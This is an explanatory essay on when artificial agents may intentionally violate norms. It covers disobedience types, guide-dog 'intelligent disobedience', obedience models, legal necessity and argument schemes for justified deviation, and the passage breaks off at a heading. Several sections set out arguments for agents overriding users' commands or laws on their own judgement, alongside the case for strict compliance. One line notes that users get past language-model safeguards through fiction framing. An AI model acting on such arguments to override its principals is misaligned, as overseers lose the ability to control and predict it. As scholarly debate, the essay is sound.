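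Slavkovik and colleagues define an excuse more narrowly, as an argument that complying was outside the agent's control. They also cite an earlier classification of excuses into five kinds: ignorance, inability, a conflicting norm, a different interpretation of what the norm covers, and everyone else doing the same. Two of these fit better in other categories, because a more important conflicting norm may justify the violation, and arguing that the norm does not cover the case amounts to denying that there was a violation.

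### Four types of intentional violation

Slavkovik and colleagues use "disobedience" only for intentional violations. They distinguish four types by the argument the agent offers, whether it wants others to know, its attitude to the sanction, and the response it expects from the institution.

| | Direct disobedience | Norm exception | Civil disobedience | Trolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument offered | No justification | Justification | Explanation of why the norm should change | None |
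| Publicity | Hides the violation | Indifferent | Wants it seen | Wants it seen |
| Attitude to sanction | Wants to avoid it | Wants to avoid it | Accepts it | Wants it |
| Expected response | None | A finding that no obligation arose | A change to the norm | A change to the sanction |

Two of the paper's six examples are direct disobedience. In one, the taxi speeds just to arrive sooner. In the other, a man who has already drunk two beers asks his house robot for another, but the robot's battery is low, so it goes to charge instead. The man may be too drunk to notice. Agents that disobey directly either expect not to be caught or think the gain is worth the penalty. The paper's text allows them excuses or explanations, but its summary table lists no argument for them.

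Two more examples are norm exceptions. One is the taxi with the medical emergency. In the other, a robot guide dog disobeys a command to walk forward at a green light because it detects a car running a red light. In both cases, the agent would act the same way whether or not anyone was watching.

The term "norm exception" is ambiguous. The agent expects a finding that no obligation arose, meaning that the norm did not apply, but the institution in the same paper records a breach and then waives the sanction. The taxi's case is therefore a justified violation in the sense used here. Whether the guide dog's case is one depends on how its designers wrote the norm. The dog committed a justified violation if they told it to obey every command, but no violation if they told it to obey every safe command.

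In the example of civil disobedience, an automated moderator on a social media platform enforces a ban on explicit content, which includes images of female nipples. The ban also applies to pictures of breastfeeding and videos that teach women to examine their breasts for cancer. Activists post such images openly, knowing that the platform will ban them, because they want it to change the rule.

Slavkovik and colleagues draw on several writers to describe the features of civil disobedience. The protester acts in public, appeals to a moral principle that conflicts with the norm, and preferably avoids violence, because it distracts from the message. She also accepts punishment and breaks only the norms she objects to. The activists fit this description well. However, the last condition is very strict, since it would exclude people who block a road to protest against a war but do not object to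 traffic law.

The final example is a driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to see that he can afford the fines. This is trolling, and it suggests that the sanction is too weak for rich people. The owner is the one who wants to show off, and the car may have no attitude to fines. To apply the scheme to software, an institution must first decide whether to consider the program's reasons or those of the person who configured it.

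### Cases that fit badly

Suppose a taxi speeds to hospital with a passenger who is clutching his chest, and the doctors find only indigestion. Whether the taxi was justified depends on which of the three views Ferzan discusses is correct. If justification depends on the facts, the taxi has at most an excuse. If it depends on what the agent believed, the taxi was justified. If it requires both, as on the dual view, the taxi was not justified. On that view, a taxi that speeds merely to save time is also not justified, even if its passenger is having a heart attack that it has not noticed.

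Marcia Baron (2005), in *Justifications and Excuses*, argues that a reasonable but false belief can justify an act, not just excuse it. Her view suits norms meant to guide decisions, because an agent can act only on the evidence it has. Slavkovik and colleagues require that reliable evidence does not contradict the agent's argument. The hospital's report contradicts the claim that the passenger was having a heart attack, but not the claim that he had the symptoms of one. Institutions therefore need to decide in advance which claim an agent has to support.

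A justified violation may also be secret. For example, the taxi may try to hide the whole journey because the passenger does not want anyone to know about his illness. Such a violation is hidden, like direct disobedience, but its justification resembles that of a norm exception. In the scheme of Slavkovik and colleagues, a waiver requires a justification that the institution has checked, whether or not the agent disclosed the violation. If the taxi never gives its reason, the institution will treat it as an ordinary offender, even though its reason was good. Giving the reason to the institution in confidence would protect both the passenger and the taxi.

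Mixed motives are harder to handle because the scheme gives each violation exactly one type. Suppose the taxi carrying the sick passenger also earns a bonus for fast journeys. The bonus does not make the emergency less serious, so it seems wrong to refuse a waiver merely because the taxi also profited. It is more useful to ask whether the emergency alone was reason enough to speed, and whether the taxi drove faster than the emergency required. If the taxi kept speeding after leaving the hospital, the institution can treat that as a separate, unjustified violation.

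Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme has no category for an intentional violation that deserves an excuse, such as one committed under duress. They classify a violation with an accepted excuse as unintentional, and they mention duress among the excuses that other writers recognise. But a driver who speeds because a passenger is pointing a gun at him is speeding on purpose.

Slavkovik and colleagues leave out whistleblowing, in which someone discloses an organisation's information to reveal a danger to the public. They regard it as specific to privacy and point out that, unlike civil disobedience, it can be anonymous. It also fits none of their four types. An employee who leaks evidence of a faulty brake wants the evidence to be public but may want to hide her name, so publicity of the evidence has to be separated from publicity of the person. She wants to avoid punishment, as in a norm exception.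 She hopes the brakes will be repaired, but the four types cover only changes to norms and sanctions or a finding about the violation itself. She may even think the confidentiality rule is a good one. If she stays anonymous and gives the institution no justification it can check, it will class her with the taxi that speeds to save time.

### Declared non-compliance

In declared non-compliance, an agent openly states that it will break or has broken a norm, and gives its reason. A taxi can report an emergency before it speeds up, but the guide dog has no time to announce a violation first and can explain itself only afterwards.

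Being open about a violation has practical benefits. Advance warning lets other agents adapt, which matters most for coordination norms such as keeping left. Stating a reason lets the institution check it while the evidence is fresh, and shows newcomers who are learning the norms from others' behaviour that the case was unusual. An agent that relies on escaping notice has to avoid saying anything that would let others infer the violation.

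Declaring a violation does not prove that it was justified. The rich owner is as open about speeding as the activists are about their images, and a taxi can invent an emergency or honestly misjudge its passenger's condition. Silence is equally weak evidence of guilt, since an agent may be protecting someone's privacy or may not care who knows.

An institution can make the declaration obligatory, for instance by requiring any driver who exceeds the speed limit to report doing so within an hour. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the one about the white fence. A driver who reports on time meets this obligation but has still broken the speed limit.

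## The argument for letting agents violate norms, and the case for strict compliance

Anyone who builds an artificial agent has to decide whether it should be able to break norms at all. Many researchers on multi-agent systems think that it should. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Norms serve purposes, such as keeping visitors to a park safe.
2. The people who write norms do not foresee every situation.
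3. In some unforeseen situations, complying with the norm defeats its purpose.
4. The agent on the spot can sometimes recognise such a situation.
5. Therefore, the agent should be able to violate the norm.

The ambulance blocked by the bollards illustrates the first three premises. Defenders of strict compliance seldom contest these premises. Instead, they doubt that agents recognise exceptions well enough, and they worry about abuse.

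### Supporters of the argument

Some supporters start from the view that a rule nobody can break is not a norm. The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot argued in the early 1990s that norms belong in a system only where agents can fail to do what they ought to do. The cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (2013) agrees in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, arguing that someone who could not have acted otherwise has not obeyed anything.

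This point about the word "norm" does not by itself show that designers should let agents break rules. A town that prefers bollards can agree that it no longer has a norm against vehicles and still keep them.

Bench-Capon and Modgil argue on practical grounds that agents in open systems will meet situations nobody foresaw, so they need to reason about the values behind the norms and sometimes violate the norms to serve those values. Singh and Singh hold that a responsible agent normally respects norms but should deviate when following them blindly would make the outcome worse. They also say that the agent should not base its decision on the penalty, and that an institution should first judge whether the decision was legitimate and then set the sanction accordingly.

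Slavkovik and colleagues add that if an institution makes violations impossible, it never hears the reasons that could show which of its norms need improvement. They also warn that software makes regimentation tempting, because people are easier to constrain online than in the street. An institution that moves an activity online and blocks every violation may infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly argues that absolute compliance by AI systems may become feasible and still be undesirable for society.

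### The guide dog that refuses to cross

Guide dogs are the usual evidence that an agent on the spot can recognise an exception to a rule. Trainers teach the dogs to refuse a command to walk forward when a car is coming, and researchers call this intelligent disobedience.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes five steps, drawn from earlier work with Peter Stone, that a robot would need to follow to do the same. The robot must hold a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe. It must understand what the handler wants at the moment, such as reaching a shop, and infer how she plans to get there. It then checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal. If so, it mediates, perhaps by asking a question, proposing another route or refusing. If the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that the handler cannot manage, a good guide robot might suggest a different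 route before the turn.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the situation as a game between a leader (the handler) and a follower (the dog). At each step the leader proposes an action. The follower either carries it out or refuses, in which case nothing changes. Some actions reach the leader's goal, some harm her, and the rest do neither. The leader knows which actions reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm, while the follower scores 1 for refusing a harmful action and −1 for refusing a harmless one.

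Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe route to the goal exists, the leader reaches the goal when both sides play their best, even though the follower has the final say on every action. But the game can contain "safety traps", which are sets of states where no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the trap. A handler on a traffic island with fast cars on all sides is in a similar position. The follower can protect her there indefinitely, and its payoffs even favour staying because it scores a point for each harmful proposal it refuses.

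The proof assumes that the follower classifies every action correctly and that the surroundings do not change. It shows how well refusal works for an agent that recognises exceptions, but does not show that real agents recognise them. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that AI systems make mistakes, so a real follower might obey a harmful command.

Working guide dogs are better evidence, but their task is unusually favourable. The dog can see a car that the handler cannot. Refusing means standing still, which is usually safe, and the handler can repeat the command a moment later if the dog was wrong. A taxi that speeds to hospital lacks this safety margin because speeding is itself dangerous. More importantly, although the handler did not know about this particular car, the dog's trainers anticipated cars. Guide dogs therefore show that an agent can apply a foreseen exception to a new case, but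 not that it can recognise a kind of exception its designers never considered.

Mirsky is cautious about extending the example. Robots that override people mostly do so in navigation, where goals are clear, rules are well defined and sensors give reliable information in real time. In surgery, education and mental health care, goals are harder to infer and the results of a decision may take a long time to appear. Mirsky recommends starting with robots in fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before moving to areas like law enforcement, and leaving ultimate control with human designers.

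### An agent with gaps in its own model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when the agent's understanding is incomplete. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot's goal is to serve her values, but it has to infer them from her orders, and it may then follow the latest order or do something else.

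If its model of the person giving orders is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The best possible robot obeys every order only if she never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of her values.

The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations where each action had ten features that might matter to her, a robot whose model omitted some of them disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model had a much milder effect. The robot became more obedient but still did better than one that always obeyed.

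Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that it is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it estimates the person's values from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to take the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check. If the robot fails too often, it is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

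This result implies that an agent in an unforeseen situation improves on the rule only if it is aware of the feature that the people who wrote the rule missed. The ambulance driver knows about heart attacks even if the designer of the bollards never thought of them. A program may share the rule's gap, especially if the same people chose what the program can represent. An agent can also be unaware of the danger that the rule was there to protect against. The head of operations at Brandizzo did not know about the next train when he let the crew start work.

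### Rules as protection against bad judgement

Frederick Schauer developed the general case for following rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Someone who is allowed to depart from a rule whenever it seems to defeat its purpose will also depart from it when she has misjudged the situation. If the people applying a rule are hurried, biased or badly informed, their errors may do more harm than the rule's. It can then make sense to have them follow the rule even when it gives the wrong answer.

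Schauer noticed that this puts the rule-maker and the person subject to the rule in different positions. A driver who is certain that she faces a real exception has good reason to break the rule. The rule-maker knows that many drivers who feel equally certain are wrong, so it has good reason to demand compliance from all of them. Neither is mistaken, so an institution can accept that agents should be able to violate a norm and still refuse to tell them that they may. But Schauer allowed especially strong reasons to override a rule.

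Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, explained how a rule can settle a question without being one more consideration to weigh. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes Ann, whose friend offers her an investment that she must accept or decline by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she turns it down without assessing it. Her tiredness does not make the investment any worse, but it is a reason not to act on her own opinion of it. Raz called this an exclusionary reason.

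On Raz's account, a legitimate rule works in a similar way. An authority is justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by judging for themselves. Suppose officials set a speed limit by weighing the danger of fast driving against the value of shorter journeys. A driver who weighs the limit against her wish to arrive sooner counts that wish twice, because the officials have already considered it. If she always redoes their reasoning, she gains nothing from having a rule.

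This argument covers only considerations that the authority took into account. If the officials never thought about a passenger having a heart attack, the limit does not reflect any judgement about him. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones, which helps to show when an agent could safely depart from a rule. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though it may be wrong by very little. Another total might be out by thousands and nobody would notice without adding the column again. Raz took no position on whether authorities lose their claim to obedience when they are clearly wrong, but he pointed out that people could disregard clear mistakes without redoing the authority's work, whereas looking for large hidden mistakes would mean redoing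 all of it. Keeping an ambulance away from a dying man is a clear mistake, while setting a limit of 50 km/h where 55 would be slightly better is not.

### Judging the permission as well as the act

A single case in which breaking a rule does good is not enough to justify a general permission to break it. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an action that falls under it. If a boy asks his father why a certain man went to jail, the father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father answers that it protects people from harm. A legislator designing the practice should consider its consequences for society, while a judge applying it should ask whether this person broke the law.

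Rawls used the distinction to answer a well-known objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best consequences overall. The objection was that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if this would deter a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls replied that somebody must have the authority to order the hanging, so the utilitarian has to assess the institution that grants that authority. He imagined an institution called "telishment", in which senior officials may secretly frame an innocent person whenever they think society will benefit. Nobody could check whether the officials were acting within their powers, and citizens would not know whether a convicted man was guilty or whether they might be next. Given these problems, the institution's benefits look very doubtful.

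Rawls's example concerns officials who impose penalties rather than agents who break rules, but the same method applies. Anyone who proposes that agents may violate norms whenever they judge it best has to say who checks the agents' judgement and how other people will behave once they know about the permission. Promises are the closest parallel. Few people would rely on promises that could be broken whenever this seemed best on the whole, and MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes summarise Rawls's view that a useful practice of promising would not include a rule allowing this.

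Rawls allows some exceptions. According to the philosophy website Rational Realm, he thought that the practice of promising includes defences for severe circumstances, even though nobody has fully listed them. In ordinary cases, however, it gives people no general permission to decide by weighing consequences. The blog post *Rawls and Rules* (2010) adds that, on this view, an apparent exception makes the rule more specific. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life would then be using a defence that the practice already contains. This account fits promising better than it fits norms that a designer writes for a new system, because those norms have no long-established defences.

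### Predictability and manipulation

People lose something when they cannot count on others to follow a rule, even if every violation is well meant. Rawls compares punishment to a price system, which is not much use if prices change at random from day to day. The loss is largest with coordination norms such as driving on the left.

Castelfranchi thinks agents should be able to violate norms, but he also describes how much ordinary social life depends on people following norms without considering their purpose. For example, a mother wants her child to brush his teeth to prevent decay. The child does it to please her, and the brushing works whether or not he understands decay. Castelfranchi thinks citizens often obey governments in the same way, and that no society could avoid this entirely, because nobody can understand the purpose of every rule. He also warns that citizens who do not understand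 a rule cannot tell whether it serves everyone or only the people who made it.

An agent that makes exceptions to its rules also gives people a reason to fake exceptional situations. Mirsky notes that users already get around the safeguards of language models by presenting harmful requests as hypotheticals or fiction, and warns that people could exploit an agent's capacity for disobedience in the same way. The agent's maker may misuse this capacity too. Singh and Singh mention an "assertive" driving mode, announced by Tesla, that let its cars roll slowly through junctions where traffic laws generally require a full stop. This saved time, but no emergency required it. The mode led to a safety recall in January 2022.

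### Agents that follow the law

The strongest recent proposal for strict compliance, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), argues that designers should make AI agents comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever this helps the user and they expect to get away with it. A government staffed by henchmen would be more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people, because human officials are more likely to refuse unlawful orders. Punishing violations afterwards would be a weak safeguard, since legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

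O'Keefe and colleagues also appeal to legitimacy. In a democracy, elected legislators make the laws, but nobody elected the engineers who decide which values an agent will pursue. An older objection to such proposals was that computers could follow only a few rules that programmers had translated into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language, reason about them and look up how they have changed.

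According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a further advantage of agents that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct is that they would comply even without sanctions. An agent that merely compares the fine with the profit would comply only when somebody was watching.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. They are open to letting an agent sometimes do what it thinks may be illegal, and they are unsure whether requiring agents to follow the law makes sense outside the highest-stakes settings. A law-following agent must also be able to disobey its user, refusing an illegal instruction much as a guide dog refuses an unsafe one. Supporters of strict compliance and supporters of violability can therefore agree that an agent should not do whatever its user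 says, but they disagree about whether it may put its own judgement above the law.

### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare tried to combine the benefits of firm rules with those of judging each case on its merits. He described two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, and feel reluctant to break them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best given all the facts. They use critical thinking to choose good principles and to decide what to do when principles conflict or a case is very unusual.

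Hare imagined an archangel who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias. The archangel could judge every case by critical thinking and would not need principles. At the other extreme is someone who cannot think critically at all and has to take principles from others. Real people are somewhere in between. Under pressure, they easily persuade themselves that their own case is special, so Hare advised them to keep to good principles most of the time.

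Castelfranchi gives a similar account of a driver who normally stops at red lights without thinking about it. When an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind her, she becomes aware of the rule and may decide that it is better to break it. The siren works well as a trigger because it is loud, specific and rare in ordinary traffic.

Bernard Williams objected that a person cannot combine the two levels, because someone who sincerely feels bound by a promise cannot at the same time regard that feeling as a useful device. The objection has less force for software, because designers can do the critical thinking in advance and give the agent firm rules to follow. But people and programs alike still have to know when to switch from following principles to thinking critically, which requires recognising that a case may be an exception. Under Hare's scheme, designers should make such switches rare,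 but the scheme includes no method for recognising when one is needed.

### How often the agent may be wrong

A simple model with invented numbers shows how accurate the agent has to be. Compared with complying, violating a norm gains B if the case is a true exception and costs C if it is an ordinary case. Every violation also costs E, because other people can no longer predict as well what the agent will do. Let p be the probability that the case is a true exception. Violating is better on average if

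pB − (1 − p)C − E > 0, which is equivalent to p > (C + E)/(B + C).

With B = 100, C = 40 and E = 5, the threshold is 45/140, or about 0.32. An agent that is only 40% sure should therefore violate the norm, with an expected gain of 11. This result favors violability, provided that the agent's 40% is accurate.

Suppose the agent meets 1,000 cases, of which 10 are true exceptions, and recognises 8 of them. Each recognised exception gives a net gain of 95, for a total of 760. The agent also violates the norm in some ordinary cases that it mistakes for exceptions, and each of these false alarms results in a loss of 45.

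| Policy | Gain from true exceptions | Cost of false alarms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violate, with false alarms in 5% of ordinary cases | 760 | 2,227.5 | −1,467.5 |
| Violate, with false alarms in 1% of ordinary cases | 760 | 445.5 | 314.5 |

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% leads the agent to make about 50 unjustified violations for every 8 justified ones, because there are 990 ordinary cases. When it believes that it has found an exception, it is right only 14% of the time, well below the threshold of 32%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it is right 45% of the time. Complying and violating do equally well when the rate is about 1.7%.

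The less accurate agent, with 5% false alarms, would still lose about 1,278 even if it recognised all ten true exceptions, because nearly all the damage comes from ordinary cases. If instead a true exception were worth 1,000, as it might be when someone's life is in danger, the agent would have a net gain of about 5,733. This supports the common view that agents should break rules to save lives but not to save a few minutes.

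Even the more accurate agent has only a small advantage. The model includes a loss from unpredictability only when the agent violates the norm, but people who know that it might do so may take precautions every time they deal with it. If these precautions cause a loss of about a third of a unit per case, they cancel the whole gain of 315. Manipulation could also cancel the gain. People who learn which story makes the agent set a norm aside will tell it in ordinary cases, which will raise the false-alarm rate.

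The dispute therefore depends on whether the agent can recognise exceptions. Supporters of letting agents violate norms usually claim only that an agent "sometimes" recognises a true exception, which is too weak, because such an agent may also see many exceptions that are not there. Their argument requires either that the agent seldom mistakes an ordinary case for an exception, or that the norm's true exceptions are so serious that many such mistakes are worth tolerating.

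## Which reasons justify a violation

Even an agent that reliably recognises unusual situations needs a standard for deciding which of them justify breaking a norm. A passenger's heart attack is a good reason for a taxi to speed, but being late for a film is not. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed different standards, which give the same answers in these two cases but different answers in harder ones.

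### What impartial people would publicly allow

In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, the philosopher Bernard Gert describes a two-step procedure for deciding whether to break a moral rule, such as the rule to keep promises or to obey the law. The first step is to describe the violation using only its morally relevant features. Gert lists ten, including the harms the act would cause or prevent, any special duties between the parties, whether a morally better alternative exists, and whether the situation is an emergency. The second step is to estimate what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed, and compare that with what would happen if everyone knew it was not allowed. Gert thinks people act arrogantly if they break a rule but would not want everyone to know that such violations are allowed.

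The taxi with the sick passenger breaks a traffic law and puts other road users at some risk, but it does so in an emergency and may prevent a death. If everyone knew that drivers may speed in such cases, some people would misjudge the symptoms and a few would lie about them, but more patients would reach hospital in time. The size of the fare is irrelevant. If an ambulance is two minutes away, however, the taxi has a better alternative, so speeding is a different kind of violation and needs a separate assessment.

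Slavkovik and colleagues use Gert's work to sort violations into three grades. A violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial and reasonable agents would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. They consider the taxi's violation in a medical emergency and the guide dog's refusal to cross strongly justifiable. They consider it unjustifiable to speed just to arrive sooner or to show off one's wealth. They based these classifications on their own judgement, not on a survey.

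Weakly justifiable violations are the difficult ones because, as Gert explains, informed and impartial people can still rank harms differently or disagree about how others would behave if a rule were relaxed. For example, a lower speed limit takes a small freedom from millions of drivers to prevent some deaths and injuries, and reasonable people disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Gert leaves such questions to politics and the law, which settle them in practice without ending the moral disagreement. An agent that commits a weakly justifiable violation is therefore acting on its own view in a dispute that other people have an equal claim to decide.

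### The legal defence of necessity

Criminal courts use more specific conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, has four main ones:

1. The defendant faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser.
2. The defendant acted reasonably to prevent imminent harm.
3. The defendant reasonably expected the act to prevent that harm.
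4. The defendant had no reasonable legal alternative.

A judge may also require the defendant to have surrendered to the authorities as soon as it was safe. The defendant must show that each condition was more likely than not met.

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) requires that the defendant actually believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person would have believed it too. The act must not have created a greater danger than the one it avoided, and the defendant must not have substantially contributed to the emergency. Under this last condition, a taxi that let its battery run down would have a weak case for stopping on a motorway.

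The necessity defence in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* is also limited to situations that legislators have not already settled. It does not apply if the law provides an exception or defence for the specific situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the justification.

Hoffheimer documents in *Codifying Necessity* that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence, and that the states that did enact one restrict it significantly. The Ninth Circuit's instruction shows that courts may recognise the defence anyway. Still, the legislators' reluctance suggests that they share the worry behind strict compliance, that people allowed to weigh harms for themselves will do it badly.

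### Interests, values, the public good and protest

Singh and Singh classify reasons by what the violation is meant to promote. They illustrate four kinds with a self-driving car:

- **Interests of the people it serves.** The car crosses a solid line to avoid an accident that might injure its passenger.
- **Values of the people it serves.** It drives at night with its headlights off because its passenger values privacy and has nosy neighbours.
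- **The public interest.** It blocks a vehicle that is trying to join the road, so that an ambulance can get through, although a civilian car has no authority to do this.
- **Protest.** It blocks a foreign dignitary's path to protest against human-rights violations and against laws that favour senior politicians.

A reason of one of these kinds can still be too weak to justify a violation. Driving without headlights may protect the passenger's privacy, but it endangers pedestrians, and it is hard to imagine an impartial person publicly allowing it.

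Singh and Singh take their criteria for protest from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. Like other civil disobedience, a protest should be open, peaceful and aimed at changing the law, but it should also be on behalf of people who lack political power. They add that a protest may prove objectively valid later, if the norm changes. A change in the norm is weak evidence that the protest was valid, since legislatures sometimes repeal good laws and keep bad ones.

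Singh and Singh also conclude that an agent has no obligation to deviate from a norm if it cannot predict that compliance will do harm, or if the link between compliance and harm is too tenuous. They draw on *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, in which railway workers helped a man with a package onto a moving train. He dropped the package, which contained fireworks, and the explosion knocked a scale onto a woman on the platform. New York's highest court held that the railway was not negligent, because its workers could not have foreseen harm to her. The case concerned compensation for an accident, so it supports Singh and Singh's conclusion only by analogy.

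### Three questions about a car on the wrong side of the road

Singh and Singh judge whether a reason is good enough by adapting a theory from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas held that people who speak in public make three kinds of claim, and that others can challenge each of them. Singh and Singh apply the same three kinds to acts: an objective claim about the facts, a subjective claim about the agent's beliefs and intentions, and a practical claim that the act was justified in its social context.

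They correspond to the three tests for the car that crossed the centre line and said that it did so to avoid a collision. The claims can fail separately, as these invented versions of the event show:

| What happened | Was a collision imminent? (objective) | Did the car cross because it expected one? (subjective) | Was crossing wise? (practical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry stopped dead, and the car moved into an empty lane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
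| The car mistook a plastic bag for a rock and moved into an empty lane | No | Yes | Yes, on what it believed |
| The car moved into an empty lane to overtake a lorry, unaware that the lorry was about to shed its load | Yes | No | Yes, by luck |
| The car moved into heavy oncoming traffic to avoid a minor bump | Yes | Yes | No |

Singh and Singh hold that a defensible act should be valid in all three respects, so only the first car is justified. The Hawaii statute is more favourable to the car that saw a rock, because its defence depends on what the actor believed to be necessary, with limits for people who were reckless or negligent in judging the need.

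Most of the difficulty lies in the practical question, which has to cover both the size of the risks and the alternatives, such as whether the car could have braked. In the legal defence, the absence of an alternative is a separate condition, so nobody can overlook it. A designer who uses Singh and Singh's framework would benefit from separating it too.

### What the courts decided

Singh and Singh test their framework against court rulings. They prefer rulings to surveys because litigants have something at stake and their lawyers contest every claim. However, the rulings support the framework less directly than Singh and Singh suggest.

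The best fit is *Ploof v. Putnam*. Ploof was in a boat with his family when a storm began, so he tied up at Putnam's dock. Putnam's employee untied the boat, and the storm wrecked it and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity could justify mooring at another person's dock without permission. Singh and Singh classify the case as objectively valid because the facts of the storm were established. But in its leading ruling, in 1908, the court only assumed that Ploof's account was true, because Putnam had argued that Ploof had no claim even if it was. The ruling therefore shows that danger to life is a good enough reason to enter someone's property, but not how a court should check that the danger was real.

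Two cases about therapists show that context can change whether a reason justifies a violation. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man killed by a police officer sued the officer, whose therapist refused to hand over notes of their sessions. The trial judge told the jury that the therapist should have produced the notes, and the jury awarded damages. The US Supreme Court held that the law protects conversations between therapists and their patients, so the award could not stand.

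In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student named Poddar told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that her parents could sue over the failure to protect her. It did not decide whether the therapist was negligent, though Singh and Singh describe him that way.

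Both patients had an interest in secrecy, but only Poddar's therapist had been told of a threat to someone's life. The reason to keep the patient's secret is therefore much weaker in *Tarasoff*. The comparison is inexact because *Jaffee* concerned evidence in federal courts and *Tarasoff* concerned compensation under state law. *Jaffee* is also a poor example of a justified violation, because the therapist violated no duty by withholding the notes if the law protected them.

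*Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018) is the least fitting of Singh and Singh's examples. Jack Phillips, a baker with religious objections to same-sex marriage, refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and Colorado's civil rights commission found that he had broken the state's anti-discrimination law. Singh and Singh cite the case to show that personal values do not justify discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled for Phillips, on the narrow ground that the commission had shown hostility to his religion. It did not decide whether a baker's beliefs could justify such a refusal.

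Singh and Singh have a better argument for their conclusion, which comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin thought that people can have special obligations to their own community, but that acting on them is unjust if it does grave harm to outsiders, especially when the community is large or powerful. On this view, Phillips's loyalty to his religious community would not justify injuring the couple's dignity. This is a moral argument, so it can be sound even if no court has adopted it.

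The boxer Muhammad Ali's refusal to be drafted in 1967 has been cited as an example of justified protest. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1971 because the draft authorities had given no reason for denying him a conscientious objector exemption. The court did not rule that protest justified breaking the draft law.

### An argument with critical questions

Singh and Singh propose that agents use argument schemes, which are patterns of everyday reasoning whose conclusions hold only until someone finds a flaw. Their scheme for a client's interest runs as follows:

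- **Major premise:** The agent ought to protect its client's interest.
- **Minor premise:** One way to protect that interest is to deviate from a certain norm.
- **Conclusion:** The agent should deviate from that norm.

This scheme alone would justify too much, because any fraud that enriches a client satisfies both premises. Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions, which anyone may ask to defeat the argument. Three of them concern whether the deviation is objectively, subjectively and practically valid, and designers can add others for a particular field.

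Singh and Singh illustrate this with mortgage lending. A bank employee must follow norms that limit the loan relative to the property's value and the monthly payments relative to the borrower's income, and that require equal treatment of borrowers with similar incomes and postcodes. An employee who breaks these norms to earn a year-end bonus fails the practical question, but one who adjusts a limit to increase the client's profit or reduce its risk might pass all three.

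Reasons can also conflict. Suppose the employee relaxes the limits for members of her own ethnic group because she values helping them. Her reason conflicts with the public interest in equal treatment. Singh and Singh acknowledge that such cases need further critical questions about the trade-offs, but do not supply those questions.

Singh and Singh's most debatable example is a volunteer who helps poor borrowers fill in loan applications and must report their incomes truthfully. If the volunteer overstates a client's income to help him buy an expensive house, the client may be unable to afford the payments, so the deviation is not objectively in his interest. But if the volunteer overstates it to compensate for the bank's bias against minorities, they think the same deviation may be valid in all three respects.

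Gert's test and the conditions for necessity both count against the second volunteer. If everyone knew that volunteers may inflate incomes when they suspect bias, banks would stop trusting volunteers' forms, including the honest ones. The volunteer also has a legal alternative, which is to report the bias to a regulator. And the client still has to make payments based on an income he does not have. The critical questions identify what people need to argue about, but two people who answer the practical question differently will reach opposite conclusions.

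### The rolling stop

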